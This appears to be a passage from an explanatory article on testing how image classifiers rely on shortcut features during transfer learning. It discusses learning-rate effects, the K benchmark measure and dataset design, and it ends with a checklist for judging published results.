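The learning rate alone can change how much a network relies on a shortcut. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several datasets at a range of learning rates, usually until they classified every training image correctly. Their dominoes had ten classes, and the digit matched the photograph in 90% of training images. Double MNIST, which they designed, shows two digits side by side, with the brighter one as the shortcut. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across learning rates, measured on test images where the shortcut did not predict the label or, for CelebA, on the worst group.

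| Dataset and network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Dominoes, ResNet-50 | 23.3% | 34.4% |
| Coloured digits, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Double MNIST, ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| CelebA, pre-trained Swin transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Larger learning rates generally gave better results, up to the point where training became unstable. On dominoes, a remedy that did nothing could therefore appear to gain 21 points if its inventors tuned the learning rate for the remedy but not for the baseline. Changing only the batch size, or only the momentum, also moved the ResNet-18 result between 26% and 46%.

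Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to training images in which the shortcut indicates the wrong class. A large learning rate makes the network's output scores grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in its mistakes on those images. Suppose a batch of 100 images from two classes includes 10 of these conflicting images, and the network follows the shortcut on all 100. If its score for the class it picks is 1 higher than its score for the other class, the loss is 1.31 on each conflicting image and 0.31 on each of the rest, so the conflicting images contribute 32% of the total. If the difference grows to 5, the losses are 5.01 and 0.007, and the conflicting images contribute 99%, so training works almost entirely on them.

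This mechanism depends on conflicting images, which the half-image source data don't contain. The learning rate might still matter with those data for other reasons, as it did in Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but nobody appears to have tested this.

The best defence of Liu and colleagues' comparison is that they tuned the competing methods, choosing α for joint training and the penalty for L2-sp. MeRLin was also not very sensitive to its own settings on the Food-101 pair. But they set the initial learning rate for fine-tuning by convention, at a tenth of the pre-training rate, and Barsbey and colleagues recommend large learning rates as a baseline for any new remedy. A fair comparison would give every scheme the same number of trials over learning rate, batch size and momentum, and plot the results for the whole range. It should also state which images were used to choose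 the final settings, because choosing them on held-out source images favours the scheme that uses the shortcut best.

### Exaggerated strength

Few natural shortcuts are as strong as the pattern in AB. The exaggeration makes it easier to tell which feature the network used, and it can strengthen a conclusion, as Mook noted of artificial settings in general. MeRLin learned to recognise objects despite a nearly perfect shortcut, so a weaker pattern probably would not have stopped it. But pre-training's failure at full strength does not show how it would do with a pattern that was right 70% of the time.

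Testing a range of strengths fills this gap. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that used three CIFAR-10 classes and added a coloured patch to some of the dog photographs. The researchers varied the share of dogs with a patch over 17 values from 0% to 100%, trained the same small network each time, and checked whether it mistook ships with a patch for dogs. No other training images had the patch, so it always indicated a dog. The experiment therefore varied how often the cue was present but not how reliable it was, and a complete check would vary both.

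A curve of this kind is more useful if the reader knows where real datasets fall on it. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a measure for this. They train one network normally and another with extra weight on rare combinations of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. They then compare the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct labels in the worst test group:

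K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted network) / P(correct labels | ordinary network)]

A high K means that discouraging the shortcut helps a lot. In their tests, K rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell as they added noise to the backgrounds. K was 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in varied contexts. It was also low for Dollar Street, the household photographs from around the world. Networks do worse on images from some regions, but the low K suggests that a correlation between region and object is not the main reason, in which case discouraging shortcuts would be the wrong remedy.

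Bell and colleagues recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best or joint-best result on five of eight datasets. It beat choosing by average performance by at most about two points, and on one dataset it did nearly four points worse. K also requires training images in which the shortcut and the label disagree, so it can't be computed for the half-image source data.

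### Cleanly separated features

Keeping the features in separate halves lets the experimenter remove either one, but a method might succeed only because the features are easy to separate. Results on other benchmarks give reason to worry about this.

Bell and colleagues compared published scores for a large set of methods across benchmarks. Methods that did well on Waterbirds, which has pasted backgrounds, were only somewhat more likely to do well on CelebA, which has a natural correlation, and they tended to do worse on NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, came second to last on NICO++. This may be partly because NICO++ hardly tests resistance to shortcuts, as its low K suggests. Even so, someone who chose a method for its Waterbirds score could have ended up with one of the worst for their data.

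*SAGE* (2026) reports a similar reversal when it compares balanced sets of human-selected and generated images for last-layer retraining. On Waterbirds, the selected images gave 89.7% and the generated ones at most 88.6%. On CelebA, the generated images gave up to 82.6% and the selected ones 62.8%. The size of the CelebA difference is doubtful, because Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% there with selected images. *SAGE* attributes some of the difference to randomly discarding images to equalise the groups.

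Researchers can check whether a result holds for real transfer by repeating the experiment with features they did not create, as Jabbour and colleagues did with sex and age. Natural and artificial cues should be compared type by type. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how well networks label the pixels of images with artificial and real damage. The results for the two agreed strongly on average, and artificial snow closely matched real conditions, but artificial fog and changes of brightness were poor guides. Likewise, an artificial text tag might be a good substitute for the tags on hospital scans, while a coloured square might be a poor one for the shape of a pacemaker.

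### A target with no shortcut at all

In the half-image experiment, the target photographs don't contain the pattern, so a network that has learned only the pattern has no useful features for them, but the pattern can't mislead it. If the cue did appear in the target, like the red tablecloth in the charity's snapshots, an inherited shortcut could make the network less accurate than one trained on the target alone. The half-image design may therefore understate the harm shortcuts do in transfer.

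Leaving the cue out of the target data makes a low score easier to interpret. If the cue were present, a low score could mean either that the extractor lacked object features or that it had them and the cue overrode them. The simplest way to test the cue's effect is to add it at random to a copy of the target test set, without changing the training data. The difference between the scores on the two test sets measures how much the cue misleads the adapted network. A second test adds the cue to the target training images and varies how often it agrees with the label, since the best way to adapt a network can depend on that rate.

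### Small networks trained from scratch

Liu and colleagues trained a small network from random weights, whereas most people now start from a much larger network pretrained on far more data. A random start is still the right choice for their question, because pretraining on ImageNet can reverse which feature is more available before the experiment begins.

How the result would change with network size is hard to predict. On coloured digits, Barsbey and colleagues found that the learning rate changed accuracy by 3 points in a fully connected network, 23 in a ResNet-18 and 31 in a ResNet-50. They conclude that the learning rate matters more in more expressive networks. On dominoes, however, it changed accuracy by only 11 points in the ResNet-50, compared with 21 in the ResNet-18, although they tried a narrower range of rates on the larger network. The obvious check is to repeat a semi-synthetic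 experiment on three or four sizes of one architecture, all trained from random weights. A separate set of runs from public pre-trained weights would then show whether the result matters for people who start from such weights. Those runs should use a cue that is unlikely to appear in the pre-training data.

### Datasets designed by the inventors of a remedy

Liu and colleagues designed both the AB dataset and the MeRLin method, and Boland and colleagues designed both their planted cues and their distillation method. This can affect the results even if nobody cheats, because inventors know what their method is good at and are likely to stop adjusting a dataset once it shows the effect they expected. Barsbey and colleagues' largest effect in the table above is on Double MNIST, the only dataset there that they designed themselves.

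A dataset that tests a particular explanation has to contain the feature the explanation concerns, and the people who proposed the explanation are best placed to build it. AB is simple enough that anyone could rebuild it and try another method. Independent runs would be worthwhile because they can change how methods rank. In the published scores that Bell and colleagues collected, last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds, but a different method came first in their own runs.

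A held-out type of shortcut provides a stricter test. Researchers develop their method on some cues, fix every setting, and then run it once on a different kind of cue, ideally one that someone else chose. Boland and colleagues planted noise and squares, which would suit such a test. They also combined two cues in one dataset, each matched to a different class. A method developed only on squares could easily fail on noise, as patch-pasting did.

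### A procedure for reading a published result

1. Decide whether the paper claims that a failure can happen, that it tends to happen, or that it explains a real result. Then check whether the experiments match the claim.
2. Look for the single-feature controls. Unless pre-training on the transferable feature alone leads to good target accuracy, a failure with both features present means little.
3. Check how many shortcut strengths the researchers tried, and whether the same scheme won at each. If there was only one, treat the ranking as specific to that strength.
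4. Compare the tuning. Every scheme should have had the same search, including the learning rate, and the paper should say which images decided the settings.
5. Find the results on ordinary data, and compare the new method with the best simple baseline instead of the most common one. Ignore gains that are no larger than the spread between runs.
6. See whether the method also helps when there is no shortcut. If it does, some of its benefit has another cause.
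7. Look for a test on a natural shortcut, or on a type of cue that the inventors did not use during development.
8. Accept a shortcut as the explanation for poor transfer on a real dataset only if somebody removed or randomised it in that dataset, trained again, and recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy.
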